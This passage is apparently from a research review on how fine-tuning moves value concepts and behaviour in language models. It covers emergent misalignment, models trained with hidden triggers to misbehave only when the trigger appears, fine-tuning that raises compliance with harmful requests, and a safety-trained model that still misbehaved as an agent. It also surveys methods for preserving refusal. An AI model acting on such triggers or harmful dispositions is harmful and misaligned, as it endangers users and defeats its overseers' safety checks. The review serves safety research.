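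In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) made three sizes of GPT-4.1 misaligned, then partly reversed the misalignment. They trained one set of models on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and another on the insecure code, then retrained each set on correct answers or secure code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models' harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71 and fell to 0.43 after retraining. These scores count only the worst of ten answers to each prompt, so they measure worst-case rather than typical harmfulness.

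The researchers also gave the models a questionnaire based on Moral Foundations Theory. They scored the answers so that −0.5 meant full agreement with the side the original model favoured, and 0.5 meant full agreement with the opposite side. They separately asked the models to describe their own moral outlook.

| Trivia models | Original | Misaligned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral questionnaire | −0.17 | 0.09 | −0.30 |
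| Description of own moral outlook | −0.32 | 0.04 | −0.23 |

The self-descriptions returned most of the way to where they had started, while the questionnaire answers went past their starting point. The code models were less consistent. During misalignment, their questionnaire answers moved further towards the original model's side, from −0.17 to −0.29. Vaugrante and colleagues attribute some of the inconsistency to ambiguous questions.

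### Changed concepts or reversed commitments

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model's value concepts have moved, so that it no longer represents harm as it did. Another is that the concepts have stayed in place but the model now favours what it used to avoid. Cho and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment alters or flips a value direction shared by many kinds of good and bad. That would explain why training on bad code leads to bad medical advice, but it could fit either explanation. The model might represent kind acts the way it used to represent cruel ones, or it might represent both correctly and choose the cruel ones.

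Relational geometry may be unable to distinguish a model that understands care perfectly but rejects it from one that has confused care with cruelty, for the same reason that it can't detect a half-turn of the Schwartz circle. The moral questionnaire doesn't distinguish them either. The model rates how well each statement describes its own opinion, so both models would score much the same.

The models' choices rule out the possibility that training merely blurred the concept of harm. When Vaugrante and colleagues gave the misaligned trivia models a choice between a harmless and a harmful option, the models' average score for harmful intentions was 0.92 out of 1. A model that could no longer tell the options apart would have scored about 0.5. But a model that had swapped the concepts of harmful and harmless would also have chosen the harmful option nearly every time, because it would have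 classed that option as harmless.

Such a model should then describe itself as harmless, but the misaligned models did not. On average, the trivia models rated themselves 0.62 for harmfulness and the code models 0.36, both significantly higher than the original models' self-ratings. These ratings make sense if the models' concept of "harmful" was still intact and they could correctly apply it to themselves.

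The trivia models had learned to answer questions wrongly, so a simpler explanation may be that they called themselves harmful because they took "harmless" to be the right answer. This would still require an intact concept, since a model can't reliably choose the wrong one of two answers unless it can tell which is right. The code models hadn't practised giving false answers, so their self-ratings are better evidence, though the effect was smaller. Vaugrante and colleagues add that a model might learn to describe itself as misaligned without examining itself, which they can't exclude because they measured only outputs.

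Experiments with hidden triggers are further evidence that the concepts survive. Hunter and colleagues recount that Betley's team also trained models to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, and that these models were misaligned only when it was present. The same weights produced ordinary behaviour without the trigger, so training can't have erased the concepts that this behaviour relies on. The trigger may change how the model represents values for the rest of the conversation, much as role-play reversed the readings of truth in Gemma.

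The ease of repair also suggests that training did not destroy the concept of harm. Removing one direction brings decent behaviour back, and so does training on a few hundred examples, which would be very little from which to relearn the concept. The models' response to context during training suggests that they use the concept from the start. Training on insecure code made them hostile when the code was for an unsuspecting user but not when it was for a class, and the two cases differ mainly in whether someone is being wronged. Hunter and colleagues describe a related technique called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts explicitly ask for the bad behaviour. This reduces the misalignment that follows, presumably because obeying such a request is weaker evidence of the assistant's character.

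On present evidence, a reversal of commitment explains emergent misalignment better than a change of concept. This evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments measured the angles between the concepts of honesty, care and harm before and after training, or asked the misaligned models to judge strangers' conduct in enough detail to reveal a partial change. A model could still distinguish helping from hurting but no longer distinguish consent from acquiescence, and a questionnaire about good and evil would not detect that loss.

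The explanation may also depend on how long training lasts. Vaugrante and colleagues trained for only three passes through their data, and Hunter and colleagues changed traits with as few as 50 examples. *Two Timescales of Forgetting* distinguishes fast suppression of behaviour from slower drift in representations. If the same distinction holds for values, brief bad training could reverse a model's commitments and leave its concepts nearly intact, while much longer training could change both.

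## How far does ordinary fine-tuning move value representations, and does behaviour follow?

The hostile models had learned from insecure code and wrong answers. Most fine-tuning is meant to improve a skill such as mathematics or programming, and nobody picks the examples with values in mind. If this kind of training also changes a model's value concepts or its behaviour, developers have to check every update, not just those that use suspicious data.

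### Training on mathematics and code

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, took four small assistants (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B) and trained copies of each on either mathematics or programming problems. Under SFT, a copy learned to reproduce reference solutions. Under RLVR, it wrote 16 answers to each problem, an automatic check scored them, and training favoured the answers that beat the group's average:

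advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right, they all score the same, so the reward has no effect.

The researchers then tested the copies on 15 aspects of alignment, including refusing harmful requests, truthfulness, stereotyping, sycophancy (agreeing with users whatever the evidence) and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown). For each model and aspect, they averaged the results of the mathematics and programming runs, which gave 60 comparisons with the original models.

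| Result over 60 comparisons | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute shift, in percentage points | 4.96 | 1.53 |
| Clearly shifted | 18 | 3 |
| Equivalent to the original | 32 | 47 |
| Undecided | 10 | 10 |

"Equivalent" means that the researchers could statistically rule out a shift of more than five points.

SFT produced 28 improvements and 30 deteriorations, ranging from a 26-point drop to an 18-point gain. Averaging hides some of the movement, since scores on individual subtests changed by 8.76 points on average and in one case by 67.6. All three clear shifts under RLVR occurred in Llama-3.1-8B. The model became better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training, and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it made up more facts.

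A likely reason for the gap is that SFT pulls a model towards solutions somebody else wrote, while RLVR reinforces answers the model already gives. But some of the gap may instead come from the amount of training, because SFT used a peak learning rate (the size of each adjustment) two to four times as high as RLVR's and took more than twice as many steps. Elcock and colleagues also ran each combination of model, method and task only once.

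They also added a KL penalty to SFT in the two 3B-parameter models and increased its strength, β. The table covers 112 comparisons on individual subtests.

| β | Mean absolute shift | Clearly shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain SFT) | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 |

The strongest penalty halved the drift by holding the model near its starting point, so it shrank improvements as well as damage. RLVR also included a KL penalty, but with a β of only 0.005. The two β values aren't strictly comparable, because the penalty competes with a different training objective in each method. Still, such a weak penalty seems unlikely to explain most of RLVR's advantage.

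### The distance between two poles

Elcock and colleagues next looked inside the models. They chose seven concepts: refusal, sycophancy, stereotypes, corrigibility, self-awareness, power-seeking and coordination with other AI systems. For each concept, they collected examples of two opposite kinds, such as power-seeking and neutral choices, and averaged the activations for each kind at the last input token. They did this at the one layer where the two kinds were easiest to tell apart in that model. Their separation ratio compares the distance between the averages before and after training:

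separation ratio = ‖μ_pos − μ_neg‖ after / ‖μ_pos − μ_neg‖ before

In the earlier example, honest texts average (1, 1) and deceptive texts average (−1, 1), a distance of 2. If fine-tuning moves these averages to (0.8, 1) and (−0.8, 1), the distance falls to 1.6 and the ratio to 0.8, although the honesty direction hasn't changed. The ratio stays at 1 if fine-tuning rotates the direction by 90° and keeps the distance at 2, or if the honest and deceptive averages swap places.

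The ratio therefore measures only how far apart the two poles of one concept are, not how that concept relates to others. In the example of honesty, candour, tact and cruelty in a plane, every ratio would be 1.00 whether all four rotated or only candour moved, provided each concept's poles stayed as far apart as before. A developer who found a ratio of 1 for every value in a model would still not know whether honesty had moved towards candour or away from it.

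The ratio also leaves out how widely the examples scatter around their averages. If the distance and the scatter both shrink by 13 per cent, the model can separate honest from deceptive texts as easily as before, but the ratio drops to 0.87.

SFT brought the poles of several concepts closer together, particularly refusal and power-seeking, while stereotypes and coordination changed less. RLVR left most ratios near 1. The KL penalty had an intermediate effect. For example, in Qwen2.5-3B trained on mathematics, the refusal ratio was 0.87 with the weakest penalty and 0.92 with stronger ones.

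The researchers then correlated changes in these distances with changes in behaviour.

| Concept | Correlation with behaviour | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 |
| Refusal | +0.81 | +0.54 to +0.92 |
| Self-awareness | +0.81 | +0.60 to +0.93 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 |
| Stereotypes | +0.69 | +0.38 to +0.88 |
| Corrigibility | +0.65 | +0.29 to +0.85 |
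| Coordination | +0.57 | +0.19 to +0.82 |

These correlations are strong, but the widths of their intervals imply only about 20 data points per concept. The points are trained checkpoints from several models and seem to include both SFT and RLVR, a mix that could produce a high correlation by itself. Suppose ten SFT checkpoints have an average ratio of 0.85 and an average behavioural change of −8 points, while ten RLVR checkpoints average 1.00 and 0. If ratio and behaviour are unrelated within each group, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 2 points, the correlation over all 20 would still be 0.83, because SFT changes both more than RLVR does. The ratios would not help a developer predict which of two SFT runs changed behaviour more.

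The signs of the correlations are also hard to interpret. Elcock and colleagues suggest that a negative correlation may arise because the direction represents the absence of a behaviour, but this can't be the reason, since the distance between two averages is the same whichever one we call positive. Their other suggestion, that some behavioural scores run in the opposite direction, is more plausible. For corrigibility, they list a lower rate of accepting modification as the better result, whereas most safety researchers want a higher rate. Whatever the explanation, we can't tell from a drop in the ratio whether behaviour has improved or worsened unless we already know the sign for that concept.

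The measures of representation and behaviour also overlap. Several of the behavioural tests, including those for power-seeking and corrigibility, record which of two written answers the model assigns a higher probability. The directions for these concepts come from contrasting continuations of much the same kind, so it's not surprising that a model's activations on such material change along with its answers. A correlation with the model's behaviour over a long task would be more informative.

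Behaviour did not always follow representations during training. Some behaviours, such as sycophancy, worsened early in SFT and then partly recovered, while the model's representations kept moving further from the original ones, so the recovery can't have been a return to those original representations. Elcock and colleagues suggest that early updates disturb many things at once and later ones are more specific to the task. Other behaviours never recovered. Qwen2.5-3B, for instance, was 7.39 points worse at following instructions at the first checkpoint in its mathematics training and 11.83 points worse at the last.

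### Zebras, coffee and minutes

It would help to know how far fine-tuning moves concepts that have nothing to do with values. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, tracked everyday concepts through reinforcement learning. They represent a concept by the region its examples occupy, which they summarise as a cone with a minimum and maximum length. The centre line of the cone is its axis. To find it, they scale each example's activation to length 1, average the results and scale the average to length 1 again. Axis drift is then

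Δa = 1 − cos(a_before, a_after)

This measures absolute drift. A second number, the span, is the largest cosine distance between the axis and any example, so it measures how wide the cone is.

In one experiment, researchers used PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, to train Qwen2-VL, a model that processes images and text, to answer questions about pictures. They tracked visual concepts such as "breakfast", "police" and "running". Almost all the movement occurred in the last of the five layers they examined, where the concepts they plotted drifted by 0.018 to 0.033, or about 11 to 15 degrees. Pretraining moved concepts much further. In a different image model, the axes in a late layer drifted by about 0.65 to 0.87, or roughly 70 to 82 degrees, between the tenth pass through the data and the last.

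In a second experiment, closer to the RLVR runs of Elcock and colleagues, Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 school mathematics problems and followed 18 concepts that occur in them, such as addition, dollars and minutes. The average axis drift stayed below 0.000007 at every layer, which is about a fifth of a degree. A few concepts became more compact. The span for "minute" shrank from 0.711 to 0.594 in the last layer they examined, although its axis hardly moved. But the training had little effect on accuracy either, which rose only from 51.2 to 53.6 per cent on new problems.

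Tang and colleagues gave these numbers a scale by fitting two axes to the same concept in the same model, using separate sets of 50 images. The axes differed by 0.014 on average, not far below the drift under PPO. The figure for the mathematics model is too small to measure with new examples each time, so they presumably reused the same ones.

The larger problem is that each axis is computed only from examples that have the concept, with no contrasting examples to subtract, so it includes whatever all the activations in that layer have in common. In the language part of Qwen2-VL, an activation inside a concept's cone belonged to that concept only 50.7 per cent of the time, in a test with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The cone for "zebra" must contain activations from pictures without zebras almost as often as from pictures with them. When axes are this unspecific and all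 drift by similar amounts, the whole layer most likely shifted. Such a shift might barely change a direction found by subtraction.

Tang and colleagues didn't study any values or measure angles between concepts. Their results make it plausible that reinforcement learning on a narrow task leaves most concepts roughly where they were, but value concepts could be an exception.

### Justice, war and "also"

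*MENTIS* (Saha, Raina and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence that they are. The study compared instruction-tuned models of seven to eight billion parameters before and after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The prompts covered 18 concepts, including justice, peace, protest and war.

Their main measure is called torsion, and it describes how much a model's activations turn from one layer to the next. Put the activations for a prompt's n tokens in a table C_ℓ for layer ℓ, after subtracting the average row, and do the same for the next layer. Then compute

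M = C_ℓᵀ C_ℓ₊₁ / n

S = (M − Mᵀ) / 2

torsion = ‖S‖

If the next layer only scales every activation by the same factor above 1, M is symmetric, so S and the torsion are zero. If it rotates them, M is usually not symmetric. For activations spread evenly in two dimensions with a variance of 1, a rotation by an angle θ gives a torsion of √2 · |sin θ|. The torsion is 0.71 for 30° and 1.41 for 90°, but 0 for 180°, so this measure also does not detect a half-turn, which would exchange care with power on the Schwartz circle.

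Saha and colleagues computed torsion for both versions of a model and took the difference. The average shift was 1.74 for concepts the benchmark labels normative and 1.47 for those it labels factual. This gap is large relative to the variation within each group, and a permutation test gave p < 0.001. Comparing a model with itself gave almost no difference, so rounding errors don't explain the result. On this evidence, preference training affects how a model processes value-laden topics more than how it processes factual ones.

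Two results weaken that conclusion. "War" shifted more than any other concept, although the benchmark labels it factual. Saha and colleagues take this as a sign that torsion follows topics that matter for alignment, whatever their label. That is reasonable, but it makes the division between normative and factual concepts less useful. When they examined individual words in one model, "also" shifted most, followed by "allow", "sources" and "step". These words look more typical of helpful answers than of ethics, so some of the change may reflect how an assistant writes.

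The size of the effect is also unclear. Elsewhere the paper reports absolute shifts of 0.002 to 0.008, against a starting level of about 0.97 to 0.99, so the figures of 1.74 and 1.47 must be on another scale. More seriously, the appendix lists the same public model as both the before and after versions in two of the four pairs, Mistral and Llama. If the list is right, those pairs involve no preference training at all. The list may be wrong, since the reported shifts for both pairs are far larger than comparing a model with itself should produce. Until this is resolved, the OLMo pair, for which the appendix lists two distinct models, is the safest evidence.

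Torsion measures how activations change between layers while a model reads a prompt, so even a flawless result wouldn't establish the relational geometry of values, such as the position of justice relative to mercy or law. Preference training could turn the activations by the same amount in a new direction without changing the torsion. Saha and colleagues also describe their findings as correlations, and they didn't test whether the layers with the largest shifts affect what a model does.

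### Which stage sets a model's stances

The studies described above start from models that already behave as assistants. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) instead started from four base models in the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and tracked the values they expressed during supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. They adapted 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", from a dataset of prompts written by people in 75 countries, and collected five answers to each question at many points during training. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The study defines a model's value on a topic as the average probability that its answers take each stance.

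SFT changed these stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the three-billion-parameter Llama's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. That probability came close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of training. Training another copy on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, hardly raised the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15. These changes reflected attitudes already present in the data. About 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Developers typically use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them political views.

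Preference training on two popular datasets changed the stances less than SFT did. Bhatia and colleagues call the further drift minimal. That is fair for abortion, where support rose by 0.05 to 0.11 depending on the method, but harder to accept for climate change, where support rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. Both climate shifts are more than half as large as the biggest SFT shift they highlight.

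Their explanation is that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly differ in style and rarely in values. To test this, they generated 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When training favoured the supportive answers on immigration, DPO, another preference method, raised the model's support by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO left it unchanged. The researchers attribute this to PPO's KL penalty, and weakening the penalty did produce larger shifts. So preference training can change a model's stances a great deal if the paired answers differ in values and the method doesn't keep the model too close to its starting point.

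Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar result at a much larger scale. The interpretability team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models, which had also been through stages such as reinforcement learning. The SFT-only and released models scored about the same on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and a programming task that allowed cheating. The result surprised the team, and they warn against extending it to other companies' models or to later versions of Gemini.

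Both studies, like the results for mathematics and code, suggest that developers should examine SFT most closely. But all of this evidence is about value commitments. A model that goes from neutral to supportive on immigration may have the same concept of fairness as before, much as Sonya and Kano could share a concept of obligation and disagree about charity. Bhatia and colleagues didn't examine activations, so we can't tell from their results whether any concept moved.

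### From stable geometry to stable conduct

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide the best test of whether a model will go on behaving well if its measured concepts are unchanged. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 assistants on 10,000 worked examples of mathematical, programming and general reasoning, none of them harmful. Afterwards, the three-billion-parameter model complied with 20.3 per cent of a set of harmful requests, up from 10 per cent, and the seven-billion-parameter model complied with 25.3 per cent, up from 13.3 per cent.

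Zhu and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on each model before and after fine-tuning. One classified requests as harmful or harmless, and it remained about 98 per cent accurate after fine-tuning. The other predicted whether the model would refuse or comply, and its accuracy fell to that of always guessing the more common outcome. They conclude that the models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but no longer act reliably on that distinction. The fine-tuned models resemble the imagined model that has an accurate concept of cruelty and is cruel anyway, though in a much milder form, since they still did not comply with most of the harmful requests.

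The failure of the second probe may have a simpler cause. The training examples all contained long reasoning before the answer, and the fine-tuned models' harmful answers were concentrated in responses that also reasoned at length. A model trained to reason first may not decide whether to refuse until later, so there would be no decision for the probe to detect when it reads the activations before the reasoning begins. The rise in harmful answers and the success of the first probe don't depend on the second probe.

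The first probe is also limited because requests for help with a crime differ from ordinary requests in topic and vocabulary. A model could still tell them apart after losing a subtler distinction, such as the one between consent and acquiescence. The smaller model's score on a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge also fell from 69.1 to 57.9 per cent, which may mean that it lost some understanding as well as restraint. The larger model lost only about three points on that test, so it is a clearer example of a model keeping a concept after it stops acting on it.

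When the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and two small models from other companies on the same data, none showed the same combination of worse safety and intact reasoning. But one clear case is enough to show that a model can keep recognising harm while becoming more willing to help with it, a change that developers will miss if they check only the model's concept of harm.

Inferring worse behaviour from a large movement is no safer. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Anchor* that the overall size of representational movement need not track the loss of safe behaviour. Movement in a particular direction is more informative, though only moderately so. Zhu and colleagues measured how far each harmful prompt's activation had moved along the direction that separates refusal from compliance. This movement correlated with the increase in harmfulness at 0.475 in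 the smaller model and 0.277 in the larger one.

### Refusal is not justice

How much drift a study finds can depend on which concept it measures. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their tuned versions and found that the direction separating true statements from false ones hardly changed. When they used the direction from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to classify six sets of statements in the instruction-tuned version, its accuracy was within four percentage points of that of the tuned model's own direction. The refusal direction, by contrast, changed so much that the base model's version was nearly useless in the tuned model. Adding it made the tuned model refuse only 8 per cent of harmless requests, whereas adding the tuned model's own direction made it refuse all of them.

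That difference makes sense if refusal is a commitment. A base model's training text includes people refusing things, but the model has had little training in when to refuse a user, and teaching that is one of the main purposes of later training. The distinction between true and false helps predict almost any text, so the model learns it before fine-tuning, and an assistant needs it whether it informs people or deceives them.

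Similarly, a sycophantic model may represent the difference between flattery and candour well. When SFT brings the two poles of sycophancy closer together, the model may be losing that distinction, or it may just be using it less to choose between answers. Refusal is even harder to interpret in the study by Elcock and colleagues, because they derive its direction by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones. That direction probably combines recognising harm with declining to help, which Zhu and colleagues needed separate probes to tell apart.

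Refusal and sycophancy are poor substitutes for a concept such as justice. Refusal is a single behaviour, but a model uses the concept of justice in many tasks, such as judging a landlord's eviction notice, summarising a court ruling or predicting what a character in a novel will resent. A fine-tuned model might start refusing all questions about evictions while still sorting fair evictions from unfair ones as it did before. The refusal direction would change, but the concept of justice would be intact. Or the model might answer every question politely but now treat whatever is legal as just. To detect that, a researcher would have to extract the directions for justice, law and mercy before and after training, compare the angles between them, and then test the model on cases where a legal act is plainly unfair, which none of these studies did.

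Behavioural tests can also mislead. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case where further safety training on chat-style prompts made a misaligned model look well behaved in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Similarly, a model trained on questions about justice might pass a questionnaire on the subject and still treat people unfairly when it screens their job applications.

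## Can training be made to keep the relations in place?

A developer can try to protect a model's value concepts during training instead of checking for damage afterwards. The usual method is to add a penalty to the training objective that grows as some part of the model moves away from its original state. The penalty can apply to a single direction, a region made of several directions, the whole activation or the model's output. None of these penalties applies directly to the relations among value concepts, so we have to work out whether each one would also preserve those relations, such as the angle between honesty and candour.

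### Anchoring one direction

Fine-tuning on harmless material can make a model more willing to help with crimes, and a shift in its refusal direction may be part of the reason. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 general dialogues for ten passes. At several points they re-extracted the refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests and measured its cosine similarity to the original. The direction moved most during the first pass and then drifted more slowly. The drift was strong in the deep layers of all three models, although in Qwen2 it was largest in the middle layers.

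The team's penalty works on the component of an activation x that lies along the original refusal direction r:

z = r · x

They record this number before training, as z₀, for every layer and every token of the training answers. Training then minimises

task loss + α · Σ |z − z₀|

where α sets the strength of the penalty. If r is (1, 0) and an activation starts at (3, 2), moving it to (4, 2) adds 1 to the sum, while moving it to (3, 7) adds nothing.

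A weak penalty (α of 0.1 or 0.2) let the models learn freely but protected them only partly, while a strong one (1 or 2) protected them better but reduced their reasoning gains. Because most of the drift came early, the researchers tried using a strong penalty for the first few passes and then training without it. They also tried adding 1,000 examples about safety. Each cell in the table gives the share of attacks that got past the model's refusals, followed by its accuracy on reasoning problems.

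| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% / 42% | 6% / 74% | 19% / 63% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61% / 66% | 71% / 77% | 69% / 75% |
| Weak penalty throughout | 29% / 66% | 63% / 76% | 36% / 75% |
| Strong penalty, early only | 20% / 66% | 38% / 77% | 34% / 76% |
| Strong early penalty and safety examples | 13% / 67% | 9% / 76% | 18% / 76% |

The early penalty barely reduced reasoning performance, although it lengthened training by about four passes for the Llama models and sixteen for Qwen2. The safety examples partly explain the results in the last row, since they reduced successful attacks on Llama 2 to 35 per cent without any penalty. The team didn't report that comparison for the other two models, so it's unclear how much the penalty contributed to Llama 3's 9 per cent.

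Du and colleagues conclude that drift in the refusal direction is one cause of the lost safety. The penalty reduced the drift, but it also restrained training more generally. They didn't test an equally strong penalty along a random direction, which would show whether the refusal direction in particular matters.

### Protecting a region

Refusal may depend on several directions. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, represent it as a cone, which contains every activation of the form

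a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_k b_k, with no a below zero

where the b's are k directions at right angles to each other. With two directions, the cone is a quarter of a plane. They followed a cone of four directions while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found three kinds of change:

- Activations left the region. The cosine between a harmful prompt's activation and its projection onto the original directions fell from 0.91 to 0.63.
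- The region rotated. Asif and Amiri extracted the cone again and measured one minus the average cosine of the angles between the old and new sets of directions. This rose from 0 to 0.31.
- The region was compressed, with activations relying more on one direction and less on the others. The largest direction's average share rose from 0.31 to 0.53.

The compression figures need some caution because two of them are inconsistent. The paper gives the entropy of the shares, which is higher when they are more equal, as 1.25. With four directions and a largest share of 0.53, it can't exceed about 1.21. The largest share and the entropy both still point to compression.

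To explain these changes, Asif and Amiri estimated how training pushed the activations and how much of that push lay inside the original region. Measured by length, the share inside the region rose from 12 to 46 per cent. A random push in this model's 4,096 dimensions would have a share of about 3 per cent, so training acted on the region far more than chance would predict.

RefusalGuard leaves the model's weights alone and learns small edits to its activations. If δ is an edit and P projects it onto the region's directions, training minimises

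task loss + λ · ‖Pδ‖²

so the model can change freely at right angles to the region but pays for any movement within it. Varying λ shows what the penalty itself contributes:

| λ | Cosine with original region | Rotation of region | Successful attacks | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 41% | 78.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 27% | 77.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 12% | 77.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 7% | 74.9% |

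At the strongest setting, attacks succeed as rarely as they did before fine-tuning, but the task score is about three points lower. In a separate test, Asif and Amiri trained the same model on school mathematics. After training with LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices, 34 to 39 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 3.5 to 5 per cent with RefusalGuard. Accuracy in mathematics was 81.0 per cent with LoRA and 79.3 per cent with RefusalGuard.

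The most dramatic result is harder to accept at face value. After training on ten harmful examples, about 70 to 75 per cent of attacks succeeded against the LoRA version and 2 per cent or fewer against the RefusalGuard version. But 21 to 33 per cent of the RefusalGuard version's answers received the highest or nearly the highest score on a separate harmfulness rating, even though at least 98 per cent counted as refusals. Either some of those refusals contained dangerous advice or one of the two measures is unreliable.

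Both methods protect refusal, which is closer to a value commitment than to a value concept. They also don't fix how refusal relates to anything else. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) and the honesty direction is (1, 1), so they are 45° apart. If training moves honesty to (1, 3), the angle grows to about 72°, but honesty's component along the refusal direction is still 1, so neither penalty applies.

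A developer could instead build the region from directions for honesty, care and justice, which would help only partly. In the earlier example of approval, two values at right angles each gained the same component in a third dimension, and their cosine rose from 0 to 0.5. A protected region that covers only the first two dimensions would not prevent that change.

### Holding the whole representation still

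The obvious remedy is to penalise movement in every dimension. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, did this with CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. They fine-tuned it to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, and added the penalty

λ · ‖r_new − r_old‖²

where r_old and r_new are the activations for the same image in the original and fine-tuned models. They also designed a more selective penalty using a sparse autoencoder. It discourages the model from switching on features that were inactive for an image in the original model, but lets it give more or less weight to features that were already active. For example, the original model took a fire truck for a pickup truck. After fine-tuning with the selective penalty, it relied more on the ladder and less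 on the red paint, and classified the truck correctly.

| Training | CKA with original | Original features kept | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on altered image sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 100% | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 19% | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Penalty on all movement | 1.00 | 67% | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| Penalty on new features | 0.99 | 78% | 82.9% | 64.6% |

The altered sets include sketches and other unusual versions of the same objects. Here, both versions of the penalty did better than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar and unfamiliar images. Most of the movement that ordinary fine-tuning caused was apparently unnecessary.

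Penalizing changes to a model's activations during fine-tuning does preserve the relations between them. If no activation moves by more than 0.1, the distance between any two can't change by more than 0.2. But this guarantee covers only the inputs on which the developer applies the penalty. If those are all algebra problems, the activations for stories about betrayal can still move, so the developer would have to include texts about values even when the task is unrelated to them.

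Even with a CKA of 1.00, a third of the original features were no longer active, and a developer who looked only at CKA would have missed this. That figure may overstate the change, because the autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each image, so a tiny shift can replace one feature with another.

Penalising all movement is also too strict if relations make a concept what it is. In the earlier example of honesty, candour, tact and cruelty in a plane, rotating all four by 40° leaves every relation intact, but the squared movements add up to 1.87. Rotating only candour, by 30°, changes its relations to the other three, but the squared movement is only 0.27, so the penalty is about a seventh as large.

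A penalty on the relations themselves would compare cosines before and after:

Σ ( cos(c_i, c_j) after − cos(c_i, c_j) before )²

with one term for each pair of concept directions. It would be 0 for the rotation and 0.36 for candour's move. However, it would also be 0 if every value on the Schwartz circle swapped places with its opposite. To rule that out, the developer would have to add some fixed points from outside the circle, such as the directions for nursing a friend or seizing control of a company.

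### A budget for changes in output

*Drift-Constrained Optimization* approaches the problem from the other end, by limiting how far a model's answers may change. A KL penalty already discourages such change, but it lets training trade more drift for a better score. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, propose setting a ceiling before training starts:

minimise the task loss, subject to D ≤ δ

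Here D is the average KL divergence between the original and new models' outputs on general prompts, and δ is the budget.

For a small change Δ in the weights, the drift D is approximately ½ ΔᵀFΔ, where the matrix F describes how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. If g is the gradient of the task loss, moving in the direction −F⁻¹g improves the task most for a given small drift, because it favours weights that help the task without changing other answers much. Suppose changing one weight by a given amount causes 100 times as much drift as changing another, and both changes help the task equally. Drift grows with the square of the change, so for the same drift the developer can move the second weight ten times as far and gain ten times as much.

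In their experiments, Yuan and colleagues chose which layers to train and measured the drift afterwards, without enforcing the ceiling. The table shows some of their results for Qwen3-8B, which they trained to translate between more than 100 languages. The translation column covers translation out of four main languages, and the general ability column is an average over tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning. Both columns show changes in points.

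| What they trained | Drift (KL) | Translation | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.32 | −5.0 | −37.8 |
| Small added matrices, weak KL penalty | 0.23 | −0.3 | −23.6 |
| Small added matrices, strong KL penalty | 0.05 | −1.1 | −3.4 |
| Bottom 4 and top 16 layers | 0.22 | +5.6 | −3.4 |
| Bottom 4 and top 8 layers | 0.12 | +3.3 | +0.1 |

Of two models with a drift of 0.22 or 0.23, one lost 3.4 points of general ability and the other lost 23.6. So the amount of drift doesn't determine how much ability a model loses, and it may not determine how much its values change either. A low average drift can also include a few large changes. If a model's confidence in answering "yes" to a question falls from 90 to 10 per cent, the divergence on that question is about 1.76. A limit of 0.1 on the average would allow this reversal on one question in twenty, and those might be the questions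 about consent.

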